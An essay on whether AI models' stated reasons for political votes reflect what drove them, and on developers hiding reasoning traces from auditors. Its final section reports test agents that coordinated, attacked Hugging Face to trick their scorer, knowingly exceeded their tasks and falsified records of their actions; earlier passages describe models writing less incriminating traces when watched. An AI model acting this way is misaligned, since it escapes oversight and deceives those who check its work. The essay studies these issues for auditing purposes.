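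A party's name can also be legitimate information, because a short clause on asylum procedures, read without its preamble, could mean something different coming from a far-right party than from a green one. A model that takes the name into account isn't necessarily prejudiced. But the name is still a cause of the vote, so a faithful justification would have to mention it.

The prompts asked only for a vote, so there were no justifications to compare with the results. The benchmark therefore provides half of a counterfactual test. It shows that changing the sponsor's name changed many votes, in models that are now old, but not whether the models' stated reasons would have mentioned the sponsor. For the 30 km/h limit, the result makes it realistic to suspect that the sponsor affected the vote, but the benchmark doesn't test whether the sentence about road deaths shows how the model decided.

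### Advice that drifts toward the model's own view

In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay and colleagues changed the instruction instead of the motion. They had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 fictional American voters, including Margaret Anne Thompson, the Republican whose predicted and calculated votes on pensions differed. The policies covered 15 contested topics and 5 on which experts largely agree, such as vaccination and water fluoridation. Each policy had a reversed version, so a model that always answered yes would contradict itself.

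For every voter and policy, they compared a prediction of how the person would vote with a vote calculated from scores for the person's interests. They used five wordings of the first request and six of the second. In half of the scoring prompts, the model scored six consecutive five-year periods, and Fulay and colleagues combined the scores with a discount factor α:

U = sum over t = 0 to 5 of α^t × score for period t

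With α = 0.5, the last five years count 1/32 as much as the first five. With α = 1, all periods count equally.

They also asked each model for its default vote, meaning its view of the policy when the prompt describes no voter. On the contested topics, the votes for the fictional people moved toward this default when the model weighed their long-term interests:

| Model | Predicted votes that match the default | Long-term-interest votes that match the default |
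|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

Support for more immigration into the United States, for instance, rose from 59% to 92%, with the largest change among Republican and low-income voters. On the topics with expert agreement, the same method moved votes toward the experts' position. Support for restricting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75% to nearly 100%. The models' defaults also matched the experts on all of these topics, so drift toward the defaults looks like good judgment there, while the same drift looks like bias on the topics without expert agreement.

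A model advising a voter has to justify its recommendation by her circumstances, such as her illness or her grandchildren. But if nearly everyone gets the same recommendation, her circumstances may have had little to do with it. The model could have based the recommendation on its general view of the policy and then selected details from her biography that fit.

The results don't prove that this happened. Some policies may be good for almost everyone, in which case similar advice with different personal reasons would be correct. Fulay and colleagues studied how the votes shifted, not whether the reasons were faithful. One way to test the reasons would be to give Margaret good health and savings and ask for the pension scores again. If the long-term score for a yes vote stayed at 90, her medical costs did not produce it.

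Outside experiments, a citizen who asks a chatbot "how should I vote?" usually hasn't specified whether she wants a prediction of how she would vote or a judgment about which vote would serve her interests. The answer may not show which way the model interpreted the question.

### When asking for reasons changes the vote

An auditor has to ask a model for its reasons, and asking can affect the vote. Early research gave little sign of this effect. In *LLM Voting*, Yang, Dailisan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2, both long out of date, vote in a simulated participatory budget, in which residents decide how to spend public money. The models chose among 24 projects in Zurich, and the researchers compared their ballots with those of 180 students.

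In one version, before showing the model the list of projects, Yang and colleagues had it explain how its personal interests might influence its choices, so that it couldn't write reasons to fit an option it already preferred. They measured the similarity of two ballots by dividing the number of projects on both by the number on either. Two ballots of five projects with two in common score 2/8, or 0.25. GPT-4 Turbo's average similarity to the human voters was about 0.30 with and without the explanation. Llama 2's was 0.21 without it and 0.19 with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

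Writing reasons first did not make the model's votes more like people's. Yang and colleagues still thought it had great potential for explaining AI decisions, because the model returned detailed reasoning instead of only a list of project numbers. That reasoning described the kinds of projects the voter liked, but nobody tested whether those preferences determined the ballot.

Another of their experiments suggests why that test was needed. When they reversed the order of the projects, the Llama 2 voters' collective ranking had a slight negative correlation with the original ranking (−0.2, where 1 is the same order and −1 the reverse). Each reply gave a convincing rationale, and the effect of the order was visible only when the votes were added up.

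A model can also change many of its votes and still match human voters as closely as before. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, compared each model's answers with one another rather than with people's answers. They gave open models the role of a Democrat, Republican or Independent who rented, had a mortgage or owned a home outright. The questions came from an American survey about affordable housing either an eighth of a mile or two miles from the respondent's home.

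Three models answered 90 matched sets of prompts in three formats: the choice alone, the choice followed by a short explanation, and a short explanation followed by the choice. Four questions in each set asked about support for the project or a referendum vote on it, which gives 360 comparisons per format. This table shows how often the answer differed from the one the model gave when it only had to choose:

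| Model | Choice, then reasons | Reasons, then choice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.6% | 20.6% | 17.0 points |
| Phi-4 14B | 20.6% | 29.7% | 9.1 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.4% | 35.3% | 33.9 points |

Between a fifth and over a third of the answers therefore changed when models were asked for reasons first, but some would have changed anyway. An explanation written after a choice can't have influenced it, so the changes in the first column have other causes, such as random variation between runs, the different instructions, and possibly explanations the model had already written for earlier questions. These causes account for roughly two-thirds of the changes seen when reasons came first for Phi-4, but almost none for Gemma 3.

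The answers were also on a four-point scale, so a changed answer could be a move from strong to moderate support rather than a switch from yes to no. On average, writing reasons first lowered the score by 0.161 points for Qwen and 0.356 for Gemma. Phi-4's average hardly moved, because 15.3% of its answers became less supportive and 14.4% became more supportive.

What the models wrote about distance is a poor guide to how far their answers moved. Cai and colleagues counted keywords and found that references to the project's distance were more common when the reasons came first than when they came last, by 32 percentage points for Qwen, 34 for Phi-4 and 14 for Gemma. Phi-4 had the largest increase but almost no change in average support, while Gemma had the smallest increase and the largest drop in support. Cai and colleagues warn that such counts describe text and not internal reasoning.

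The experiment used small models to simulate survey respondents, not legislators, but it still shows a practical difficulty with adding reasons to a study like the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish one. Asking for reasons first may change the model's vote, and the reasons then apply to the changed vote. It would be safer to ask for the vote first, which left Qwen's and Gemma's answers almost unchanged, and to run part of the sample without asking for reasons as a check. The drawback is that reasons written after the vote can only describe it, since they can't have contributed to it.

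### Rewarding reasons that lead to the right answer

Some researchers want a model's stated reasons to contribute to its answer. In *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs*, Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model for each of 18 Swiss parliamentary candidates, 6 German parties and 21 American survey respondents. Each model learned from that person's or party's answers to policy questions, then had to write brief reasoning and answer questions it had not seen.

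The training had two stages. In the first, the model imitated examples with written arguments. For the Swiss and American data, another language model had made up these arguments, for and against each policy. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewarded the model's own attempts according to this formula:

R = 0.25 × format + 0.01 × length + 1 × correct

Format is the number of correctly placed tags around the reasoning and the answer, up to four. Length is 0 if the reasoning has the desired number of tokens and falls by 1 for each token above or below it. Correct is 1 if the answer matches the person's real answer and 0 otherwise. Reasoning that misses the desired length by 100 tokens therefore lowers the model's score as much as a wrong answer does. The formula can't take into account whether the reasons are the person's own, because the American survey recorded answers without reasons.

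The second stage improved the results in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. The best model scored 70.7 on the Swiss questions, where guessing would score 50, and 45.4 on the American ones, where guessing would score 33.3. Berdoz and colleagues conclude that reasoning improves the match with people's opinions. However, models that had only gone through the first stage had also learned to write reasons before answering, so the eight improvements show the benefit of rewarding correct answers after reasoning, rather than of reasoning itself.

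Berdoz and colleagues give an example from a model trained on a right-leaning American. The question was whether unequal chances in life are only a minor problem. Before training, the model answered no, on the grounds that everyone deserves an equal shot. After training, it answered yes. Its stated reasons were that some inequality is necessary as an incentive, and that the point is to ensure everyone has basic necessities and opportunities to improve themselves. The researchers note that both answers appeal to opportunity but frame it differently.

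The reasons in the second argument could have become a real part of how this model decides, because the model wrote them before its answer and the reward strengthened reasoning that ended in the right answer. A critic could still call them a rationalization, written to reach the rewarded answer. To find out, someone would have to edit the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Even if it did, the respondent may have had different grounds for his view. Perhaps he doesn't think about incentives and just distrusts government programs. The stated reasons would then show how the model decided but not why he holds his view, which is the possibility Wang describes. If such a model voted on his behalf, as proposals for "digital twins" of citizens envisage, it could cast the vote he would have cast but give reasons he doesn't hold.

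### Predicted votes in the European Parliament

Kreutner and colleagues came closer than the others to comparing causes with stated reasons. They collected 27,770 votes that 710 members of the European Parliament cast on 47 important proposals in 2024, and had four open models predict them. Since 77% of the votes were in favor, they used a weighted F1 score, in which each kind of vote counts in proportion to how common it is. A model that always predicted "for" would score 0.666.

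A Llama model with 70 billion parameters got the best score, 0.793, when it wrote out its reasoning first. Without reasoning, it scored 0.772. Two of the other models also improved with reasoning, but the smallest Qwen model got slightly worse, from 0.688 to 0.670. Asking that model for reasons still clearly changed its predictions. When the prompt included longer biographies, the request cut the share of "for" predictions from 95.1% to 83.7% and raised the number of correctly predicted abstentions from 19 to 199.

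Kreutner and colleagues varied what they told the smaller Llama model about a member to learn which facts mattered. The model scored 0.681 with only the member's name, 0.718 with the name and European group, and 0.722 with the name and national party. The full description, which also included age, gender, birthplace and country, raised the score only slightly further, to 0.728.

The researchers then searched the written reasoning for the same facts. When the model had the full description, 51.4% of its reasoning texts mentioned the national party, 31.1% the European group, 16.7% the country and 0.02% the member's age. The model mentioned the most useful fact, national party, most often. This is encouraging, because frequent mentions of less useful facts, such as birthplace, would have been a reason for suspicion.

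But this comparison of averages doesn't show what decided each prediction. The two figures add up to 82.5%, so at least 17.5% of the texts mentioned neither the party nor the group. Some of those predictions may have been based on the debate speeches, which made up most of the prompt. Others may have been decided by the party even though the text didn't mention it. To tell these apart, one would have to change the party while keeping the member and proposal the same, then check whether the reasoning mentions the party in exactly the cases where the prediction changes.

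An increase in accuracy is also an imperfect measure of influence. If a fact changes many predictions, half for the better and half for the worse, accuracy stays about the same. The two affiliations also overlap. A national party usually belongs to one European group, so the model could infer the group from the party, and a member's name alone can provide some of the same information. Given only names, the model mentioned the correct group at least once for 150 of 653 members who belonged to one.

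Kreutner and colleagues warn that the model's reasoning may misrepresent the actual reasons for its prediction. They suggest that facts mentioned in the reasoning may still influence the vote, because the model generates its answer from the text it has already written. This is a sensible guess, since the reasoning comes before the vote, and it is worth testing by deleting the mention of a fact and checking whether the vote changes.

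The researchers also had a model rewrite the debate speeches to take the opposite side, and human readers confirmed that 43 of 47 sampled speeches had really changed sides. When the prompt described no member, the large Llama model's votes in favor fell from 43 of 47 proposals to 32, and the small one's from 46 to 38, so the speeches affected their votes on at least some proposals. Neither Qwen model changed its votes. If a Qwen model supported a proposal and cited an argument from the debate as its reason, that explanation would be suspect, because the model voted the same way when the speeches argued the opposite side.

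When the prompt described a member, the reversed speeches mainly changed the predicted votes of members on the far left and far right, while predictions for the centrist groups stayed much the same. Kreutner and colleagues think that the models keep less consistently to positions that differ from their defaults, although they note that the rewritten speeches may also have differed in style or length. The model answered without reasoning in this test, so the results don't show whether its reasons would have changed along with its votes.

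### Reasons that resemble human reasons

In the European study, Kreutner and colleagues report that the models sometimes wrote plausible arguments, with details from a politician's life, for a position the politician did not take. A reader who knew only the argument would have no way to spot the error. Such an argument can't explain the politician's real vote, which went the other way, but it may still describe how the model reached its prediction.

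One way to try to avoid this is to compare the model's reasons with official ones. In *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, Lucau and Voicu (2026) described 15 proposed changes to Romanian law to six models and asked each model five times for the most likely justification of each change. Another language model then scored, from 1 to 5, how close each of the 450 texts came to the explanatory memorandum that officially justifies the change.

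Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of GPT-5 averaged 4.63 or 4.64, while three Llama models averaged between 3.75 and 4.00. The models did best on routine amendments and laws that implement European directives, with an average of 4.53. They did worst on unusual domestic proposals, such as one that reserved money for a particular religious institution, which scored 3.93. Lucau and Voicu write that in those cases the models produced plausible reasons from general templates instead of the actual political motivations.

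There are reasons for some caution about the scores. The judging model never gave less than 3, and it gave one of the Llama models exactly 4 for argument coverage in 97% of cases. Longer texts tended to get higher scores (correlation 0.56), and the best models also wrote the longest texts. Haiku scored higher for covering the right kinds of argument (4.45) than for getting the facts right (4.09), and it invented some article numbers and dates.

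Even with better scoring, this would not be a test of faithfulness, because the models did not vote on the proposals and so had no decision to explain. An official memorandum is itself a justification, written to get a law passed. The proposal for the religious institution, for example, may have owed more to a coalition deal than to anything in its memorandum. A model that reproduced the memorandum perfectly would have shown that it can write what governments usually say in such documents. In Wang's terms, that is good evidence of rationale generation but little evidence of explanation.

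Resemblance can mislead even when researchers compare numbers instead of arguments. In the housing survey, support fell more among homeowners than among renters when the project moved closer. Cai and colleagues measured the difference at −0.285 points for 843 real respondents and −0.242 for Qwen 2.5 14B, which counted as equivalent by a standard they had set in advance. The agreement came from averaging three groups:

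| | Democrats | Republicans | Independents | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | −0.194 | −0.335 | −0.326 | −0.285 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | −0.181 | −0.044 | −0.500 | −0.242 |

The model almost entirely missed the gap between Republican owners and renters and exaggerated the gap among Independents, and these errors largely canceled in the average. If the model had explained its average by saying that owners worry about property values, the explanation would have seemed to fit the human result, but it would have fit poorly with how the model treated Republicans.

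Wang proposes stating in advance what an explanation should explain, then comparing it with a weaker rival. For a predicted vote, the target could be how the model used the member's party. The rival could come from a second model that is given only the predicted vote and writes reasons for it. If those reasons are just as convincing to readers and just as helpful in predicting the next vote, then neither quality is evidence that the first model explained anything. Mayne and colleagues did something similar when they replaced explanations with ones from a different model family, and lost only a small part of the benefit. None of the studies of political votes made that comparison.

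### Which studies tested the reasons

| Study | What the researchers varied | Did they collect justifications? | Did they test faithfulness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, parliamentary motions | The party named as sponsor; the wording of the prompt | No | No |
| Fulay and colleagues, fictional American voters | Whether the model predicted a vote or scored the voter's interests | Yes | No |
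| Yang and colleagues, Zurich budget | Order of projects, voter descriptions, reasoning before the vote | Yes | No |
| Cai and colleagues, affordable housing | Whether reasons came before the choice, after it or not at all | Yes | No, only whether asking for reasons changed the choice |
| Berdoz and colleagues, candidates, parties and survey respondents | Training method, model and dataset | Yes | No |
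| Kreutner and colleagues, European Parliament | Facts about the member, debate speeches, reasoning before the vote | Yes, in some runs | Only indirectly, by counting which facts the reasoning mentioned |
| Lucau and Voicu, Romanian laws | The model and the proposal | Yes, but no votes | No, only resemblance to official reasons |

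## What developers let outsiders see of a model's reasoning

The studies of political votes needed only the models' answers. Most tests of whether a model settled on its vote before it produced its reasons require more material, which the developer may not share.

### Five levels of access

This table lists the levels in order, with what each allows someone to do with the speed-limit vote:

| What the outsider gets | What it allows |
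|---|---|
| The answer only | Swap the sponsor, reverse the question, check whether the justification helps predict the next vote |
| The answer and a count of reasoning tokens | Also see whether the model reasoned before voting, and whether it wrote more under one sponsor than another |
| A reasoning summary | Also look for the sponsor in a shortened account of the reasoning |
| The full trace | Also search everything the model wrote before the vote and compare it with the justification |
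| The trace with activations or weights | Also train probes, steer the model and trace the steps inside the network |

The weights are the numbers that developers adjust in training, and someone who has them can run the model on her own computers.

Auditors can use a count of hidden reasoning tokens in a counterfactual test, even if they can't read the reasoning. Suppose a model writes an average of 900 hidden tokens about a motion when party A sponsors it and 1,500 when party B does, but gives the same justification both times. The sponsor's name has then changed something in the hidden reasoning, whether or not it changed the vote. This test takes many runs. In the human-rights study by Raina and colleagues, the count for the simplest prompt averaged 1,709 tokens, with a standard deviation of 577 between cases. If repeated runs on one motion varied as much, 200 runs per sponsor would give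 a 95% margin of error of about 113 tokens for the difference between the averages, so a gap of 600 would be clear.

The number of hidden tokens a model writes doesn't show how good its reasoning is. In that study, GPT-5.4 wrote about twice as many hidden tokens with the prompt that included the court's official guide to freedom of expression as with the simplest of the three prompts, partly because the researchers had set the reasoning effort higher. With the guide, it predicted 17 of 22 rulings correctly, the same number as a program that always predicted a violation would have. With the simplest prompt, it predicted 18 correctly.

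With a summary, the outsider has some text to search, but a missing remark is even weaker evidence than it would be in the full trace. The model may not have written about the sponsor, the summary may have dropped the remark, or there may be no summary at all. Suppose the sponsor's name sways a vote, the trace mentions it 40% of the time, a summary keeps half of such mentions, and 80% of runs come with a summary. If these chances are independent, an auditor will find the sponsor in

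0.40 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 16%

of the votes it swayed. If only 20% of runs come with a summary, the figure drops to 4%. All of these numbers are invented, but the losses would multiply in the same way with real ones.

A developer could let outsiders read every full trace without letting them edit one and have the model continue from the edited version.

With the weights, auditors can run all of these tests, and other researchers can repeat them later on exactly the same model. That may not be possible with a model that runs on the developer's servers, because the developer can change or retire it. As a compromise between the last two levels, a developer could run an auditor's probe on its own machines and return only the scores, but the auditor would then have to trust the developer to run it properly.

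### Who gets what

Developers began hiding reasoning traces with the first well-known reasoning model, OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. OpenAI showed users a model-written summary instead of the raw trace. In its announcement, it gave reasons that included user experience, competitive advantage and the wish to keep the trace useful for monitoring.

Other developers were more open at first. DeepSeek published the weights of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, so anyone with enough computing power can run that model and read its trace. Anthropic displayed the trace of Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it released the model a month later, but it began to summarize long traces when it released Claude 4 in May 2025. Google moved to summaries for its Gemini models at about the same time.

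OpenAI has kept to its decision. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation* lists the content that users can normally see as final responses, reasoning summaries and tool interactions (the model's exchanges with outside programs such as a search engine). It calls the trace "protected reasoning".

OpenAI itself makes heavy use of the hidden traces. It monitors the full record of what Astra does inside the company, including the traces, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the flagship model in September 2026. It has added a similar system for customers' use of the model wherever tools are involved. By November, it was monitoring its frontier models in most internal and external settings, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

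This monitoring is unlikely to help a citizen who wonders about the speed-limit vote. It checks for unsafe behavior such as cheating or sabotage, and a model that backs a motion because of the sponsor's name does neither. A simple question about a motion may not involve any tools either. So although OpenAI can read the trace of such a vote, no one at the company may notice the party's influence.

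The same company also gives everyone the highest level of access to gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published. Scalena and colleagues and Boppana and colleagues relied on this access for their experiments. But a probe trained on gpt-oss can't be used to audit a vote by Astra, and no one knows how well the findings carry over.

A few outside organizations see more than ordinary users do. The system card for Astra includes an independent review by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, as writing that the institute found the model's raw reasoning "more compressed and sometimes harder to interpret", so the institute must have seen some raw traces.

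After OpenAI's agents (models that act through software tools) broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, two independent research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, also had traces to examine when they investigated. Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026) reports that Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that not having the traces would have greatly hindered the investigation. This is a good precedent for trusted access, although a serious incident gives a company reasons to cooperate that a disputed vote on a speed limit would not.

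### Protection against copying

The reason OpenAI now emphasizes most is *adversarial distillation*, in which someone trains a model on the outputs of another company's model without permission, often in breach of the terms of use. The think tank CNAS (2026) explains that a developer can target particular skills by choosing which prompts to use and how many. Many companies also distill models legitimately, for instance to make smaller versions of their own.

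Reasoning traces are especially useful for distillation because they show the student model the steps that led to the answer to a hard problem, as well as the answer itself. OpenAI says that traces can contain information the answer leaves out. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, names the use of traces as one of the most urgent forms of the problem.

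The companies have a commercial interest in preventing copies, but they also make a safety argument. A student model can pick up its teacher's skills in cyberattacks or biology without its safeguards. This can happen even when the training examples are harmless, since skills learned from ordinary programming tasks may carry over to attacks. The concern extends beyond the companies. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the stronger protections against distillation in OpenAI's next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, though he was scathing about the company's monitoring of the model.

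The argument is sound, but hiding the trace can only be a partial defense, because copiers can still train on answers, summaries and tool use. Its value depends on how much the exact trace adds to these, which OpenAI designed an internal study to measure. The study started several student models from the same model, used the content visible to users as the baseline, and measured how much more cyber capability a student gained from the teacher's exact traces. The same comparison could be made for traces on other subjects, such as urban speed limits, which presumably teach a student very little about breaking into computers.

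Hidden reasoning could also sometimes be extracted. In another internal test, OpenAI had strong automated attackers try to recover reasoning that a model had generated for an earlier prompt. They succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. Because the test used determined attackers, the first figure isn't an estimate of how much reasoning leaked in practice. But for a time, the restriction probably hindered researchers who respected it more than anyone willing and able to get around it.

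The quantity of text also matters, because a student model's capabilities depend partly on how many outputs the copier obtains, as the Frontier Model Forum notes. An audit of the 30 km/h motion with 200 runs for each of two sponsors would produce 400 traces on one narrow subject. A company could give a researcher that many at little risk under a contract that bans training on them. The danger of copying, though a strong argument against showing every trace to every user, is therefore a much weaker one against showing a few hundred to an auditor.

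Researchers have also proposed altering traces before release so that they make poor training material. This might suit users who only want the gist, but an auditor with an altered trace would not have the text the model wrote before its vote. If an edit removed a remark about the sponsor, she would lose the evidence she was looking for. Developers who do this should at least tell auditors which traces they have altered.

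### Harmful content and traces written for show

OpenAI also said in its announcement of o1 that it did not want users to see reasoning that hadn't been trained to follow its rules. A model asked how to make a poison may go through the recipe in its trace and then refuse in its answer, so showing the trace would reveal the recipe despite the refusal.

For most political questions this is a minor problem. A trace about a speed limit is unlikely to contain anything dangerous. It might contain a contemptuous remark about the sponsoring party or its voters, or something else offensive, but an auditor would want to know about that. A developer could also withhold only the traces that its safety filters flag and tell the auditor how many it had withheld. If the filters flagged 2% of traces under party A and 15% under party B, the difference would be worth investigating.

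Displaying traces may also ruin them as evidence. Once customers can read the reasoning, they will complain when it is rude, rambling or embarrassing, and the developer will be tempted to train the model to write more presentable traces. The trace would then become a second justification, written to please a reader. OpenAI argued in its announcement that monitoring works only if the model can express its thoughts unaltered, so the company could not train the trace to comply with its policies or suit users' preferences.

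One can set the argument out like this:

1. A trace is useful as evidence only if developers don't train it to look good.
2. If the public can see traces, developers will come under pressure to train them to look good.
3. Developers will probably give in to some of that pressure.
4. So developers should not show traces to the public.

The first step seems right. If a developer rewarded a model for traces that never mention a party, a search for party names would find nothing, whatever decided the vote. The second step is plausible, since companies routinely change their products in response to complaints. But the third is a prediction about the developers' own conduct. A company worried about giving in could publish a commitment not to train on how traces look, and let an outsider check that it complies.

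Traces can also become less informative when they are hidden from the public. Astra's traces were hidden, yet OpenAI found that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It was better at controlling what it wrote in its trace and less likely to include incriminating information there. The Stack quotes OpenAI as saying that Astra also produced empty or nearly empty traces more often. Publishing the traces might still have made them even less informative.

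Even without further training, a model may also change how it writes its reasoning when told it is being watched. In one of OpenAI's evaluations, telling Astra that someone was monitoring its trace led it to write a shorter one, as Infobae reports from the system card. Auditors of votes should avoid mentioning the audit in the prompt, because a test that includes the line "we will check your reasoning for party bias" might measure how the model reasons under inspection rather than how it votes for a citizen.

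Even if there is a good argument for hiding traces from the public, it doesn't rule out confidential access for auditors, who aren't customers and won't ask for politer traces. This access still carries a risk if the developer trains the model on the auditors' findings. Suppose an auditor reports that 12% of traces mention the sponsor, and the developer trains the model until none do. If the votes still change with the sponsor, the audit will have made the sponsor's influence harder to detect. The developer should be judged on whether the votes stop changing with the sponsor, and it shouldn't use the results of the auditor's search to train the model.

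### What the restrictions did to outside tests

The human-rights study is a modest example of what researchers lose when a model's reasoning is hidden. Raina and colleagues had three senior law students grade GPT-5.4's visible assessments against the court's own. The researchers treated the hidden reasoning as a scratchpad, like a student's notes during an exam, so they might have left it out of the grades anyway. But OpenAI's summaries of that reasoning were often empty. The researchers call the lack of usable text a "disclosure limitation" and warn against concluding that the model reasoned little.

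As a result, the study can show how good the model's legal arguments look but not whether they led to its predictions. The model might have predicted a violation because the court finds one in most such cases, then written the four-step legal analysis the court expects. With the traces, the researchers could have looked for signs of this.

The UK institute had a similar problem in far more important tests. According to the Astra system card, as quoted by The Stack, the interface for ordinary users did not consistently provide summaries during the institute's evaluations, with "up to 80% missing on long simulated cyber trajectories". These are records of a model working through a simulated cyberattack over many steps. The 80% is the worst result, not an average, and the record of a vote on a motion would be much shorter.

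A summary may be missing for at least two reasons. The provider may have failed to summarize a long trace, as seems to have happened in the human-rights study, or the model may have written too little to summarize. The second is a real possibility for Astra, whose traces are often nearly empty. The reasoning token count can help distinguish the two, which is another reason for developers to report it. A missing summary is a gap in disclosure if the model used 3,000 reasoning tokens, but if it used only 10, it probably worked out its answer without writing much down.

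According to Exame, OpenAI later asked the institute, for a time, to use only OpenAI's own models to process full traces. The institute said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

A test may produce thousands of long traces, too many for evaluators to read themselves, so they have another language model search the traces and flag suspicious ones. If that model comes from the same family as the model under test, the two may have similar blind spots, a risk that Exame says the institute itself points out. For example, if both models treat a party's name as a sensible reason, the one reading the traces might not flag it.

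Comparisons between developers suffer as well. Suppose an auditor wants to know how often the traces of two companies' models mention the sponsor, and the true figure is 12% for both. One reader finds 31% of the real mentions, which is how many the reader in Zaman and Srivastava's study found, and another finds 75%. Leaving false alarms aside, the auditor would report

0.12 × 0.31 = 3.7% for the first company

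0.12 × 0.75 = 9.0% for the second

and the second company's model would seem more than twice as likely to mention the sponsor. Using one reader for both would make the comparison fairer, though not perfectly fair, because a reader may understand one model's traces better than another's. Having people check a sample of traces from each company would show how large the error is.

The request was probably meant to prevent copying, since sending full traces to a competitor's model would put them on the competitor's servers. If so, the institute could have run an open-weight model on its own computers and kept the traces there, which would have been less restrictive. That model might be weaker than OpenAI's best, but it would come from a different family, and the institute could use the same one for every developer.

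### Laws and voluntary agreements

Evaluators have to accept conditions like these unless some rule entitles them to the trace. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gives the strongest powers to the European Commission, which can evaluate a general-purpose model under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do it. The Commission can demand access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including access to source code. This seems broad enough to cover traces and perhaps activations, although the article mentions neither. But the Commission can do this only to check compliance when other information is insufficient, or to investigate risks on a very large scale. A researcher who suspects that a party's name influences a model's votes can't use this power herself.

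The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to what an auditor needs because it mentions the trace. Signing is voluntary, but developers who sign its safety chapter agree to give independent outside evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the traces where these exist, unless the model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe. The purpose is to monitor severe risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. The code also covers harmful manipulation of large numbers of people. An auditor could try to argue that this includes advice that changes with a party's name, but that would be difficult if the effect were small and unintended.

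Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organization bases a decision about them on certain high-risk AI systems and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The organization must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act counts systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk. But Article 86 doesn't cover a chatbot that recommends a yes vote, because the chatbot gives advice the citizen can ignore and doesn't make a decision about her.

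Even where the right applies, the explanation must come from the organization that used the system, and that organization may have no more access to the trace than the person affected. A company that uses a hidden-trace model to help reject a job applicant could describe the main elements of its decision using the model's justification. If that justification is a rationalization, the applicant will receive a clear and convincing explanation that doesn't give the real reasons for her rejection.

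Apart from legal requirements, access depends on agreements between developers and government institutes. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary agreements with the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user, helped the American center's experts learn how the system was built. When they later tested the released version, they found two security flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. After further analysis, they combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent to create an attack that worked about half the time.

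That case concerned security, not reasoning, but it is good evidence that outsiders who know a system well can find problems its developer missed. Such arrangements are also selective. Two governments have the staff and standing to negotiate early access to a product, but a newspaper or university group studying votes on motions usually has to work with what any customer can see.

Micah Carroll, who works on OpenAI's preparations for AI systems that improve themselves, called for developers to adopt "shared bounds for monitorability" to avoid a race to the bottom, The Stack reports. OpenAI has also said that it won't accept a further decline in monitorability beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that its models are well behaved. Such limits would help keep reasoning traces informative, but a company could still withhold those traces from outsiders. An agreement on monitorability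 would be more useful to outside auditors if it also settled who may read the traces, how many they may read, and with which tools.

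## What an auditor gains from the reasoning trace

Developers have reasons for hiding traces, so an auditor who asks for access should be able to say what she can't learn from answers alone. The case for access rests on four claims:

1. Nobody can check a justification by reading only the justification.
2. A model's trace sometimes contains information about the vote that its answer lacks.
3. Someone who sees only answers can change the motion and watch the votes change, but can't see which considerations the model wrote down and then dropped.
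4. Some questions about a vote depend on those dropped considerations.

If all of this is true, withholding the trace leaves outsiders unable to answer some questions about a vote.

The claim about justifications is hard to dispute, since a model can write the same sentence about road deaths whatever caused its vote.

A trace can show considerations that the answer leaves out. Suppose the model first considers slower buses and leans toward no. It then notes that the motion gives no source for its casualty figure, decides to trust the figure, and votes yes. Its answer cites the figure but doesn't mention the doubt. An auditor could show that the figure affects the vote by changing it, but without the trace she would not learn that the model had doubted it. A citizen who knew about that doubt might have looked the figure up. A trace can also show whether the model took "how should I vote?"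 as a request for a prediction or for advice.

Traces may not settle these questions, and the argument doesn't show that developers should publish traces. But it does depend on traces containing information that answers lack, and that claim needs evidence.

### Evidence that traces add information

Some language models serve as monitors that check the work of other models. In tests presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, a monitor that read the trace sometimes caught problems it missed when given only the actions, Exame reports. But monitors usually check for broken rules, and a model that votes for a motion because of its sponsor may not have broken any.

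METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows in more detail what investigators can learn. It covers an attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of many agents that were supposed to work separately. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts with the raw reasoning traces.

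The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. From the attack alone, one might guess instead that they wanted to steal the answers to the test. Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and the group had already worked out how to produce answers that would have passed. But the agents believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained those answers and disqualify them, although OpenAI had not implemented any such check. An auditor who didn't know about this false belief would find it hard to explain why agents that could already pass the test attacked another company.

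The traces also showed that agents recognized the attack as outside their assigned tasks and joined it anyway. Some were interested in falsifying the record of their own actions. In the cases the investigators saw, their written reasoning was about fooling the scorer rather than people. At least 96 transcripts contained false outputs from such tampering, and all were small tests. The agents seemed uninterested in altering their traces, so the trace may in places have been a better record than the action log.

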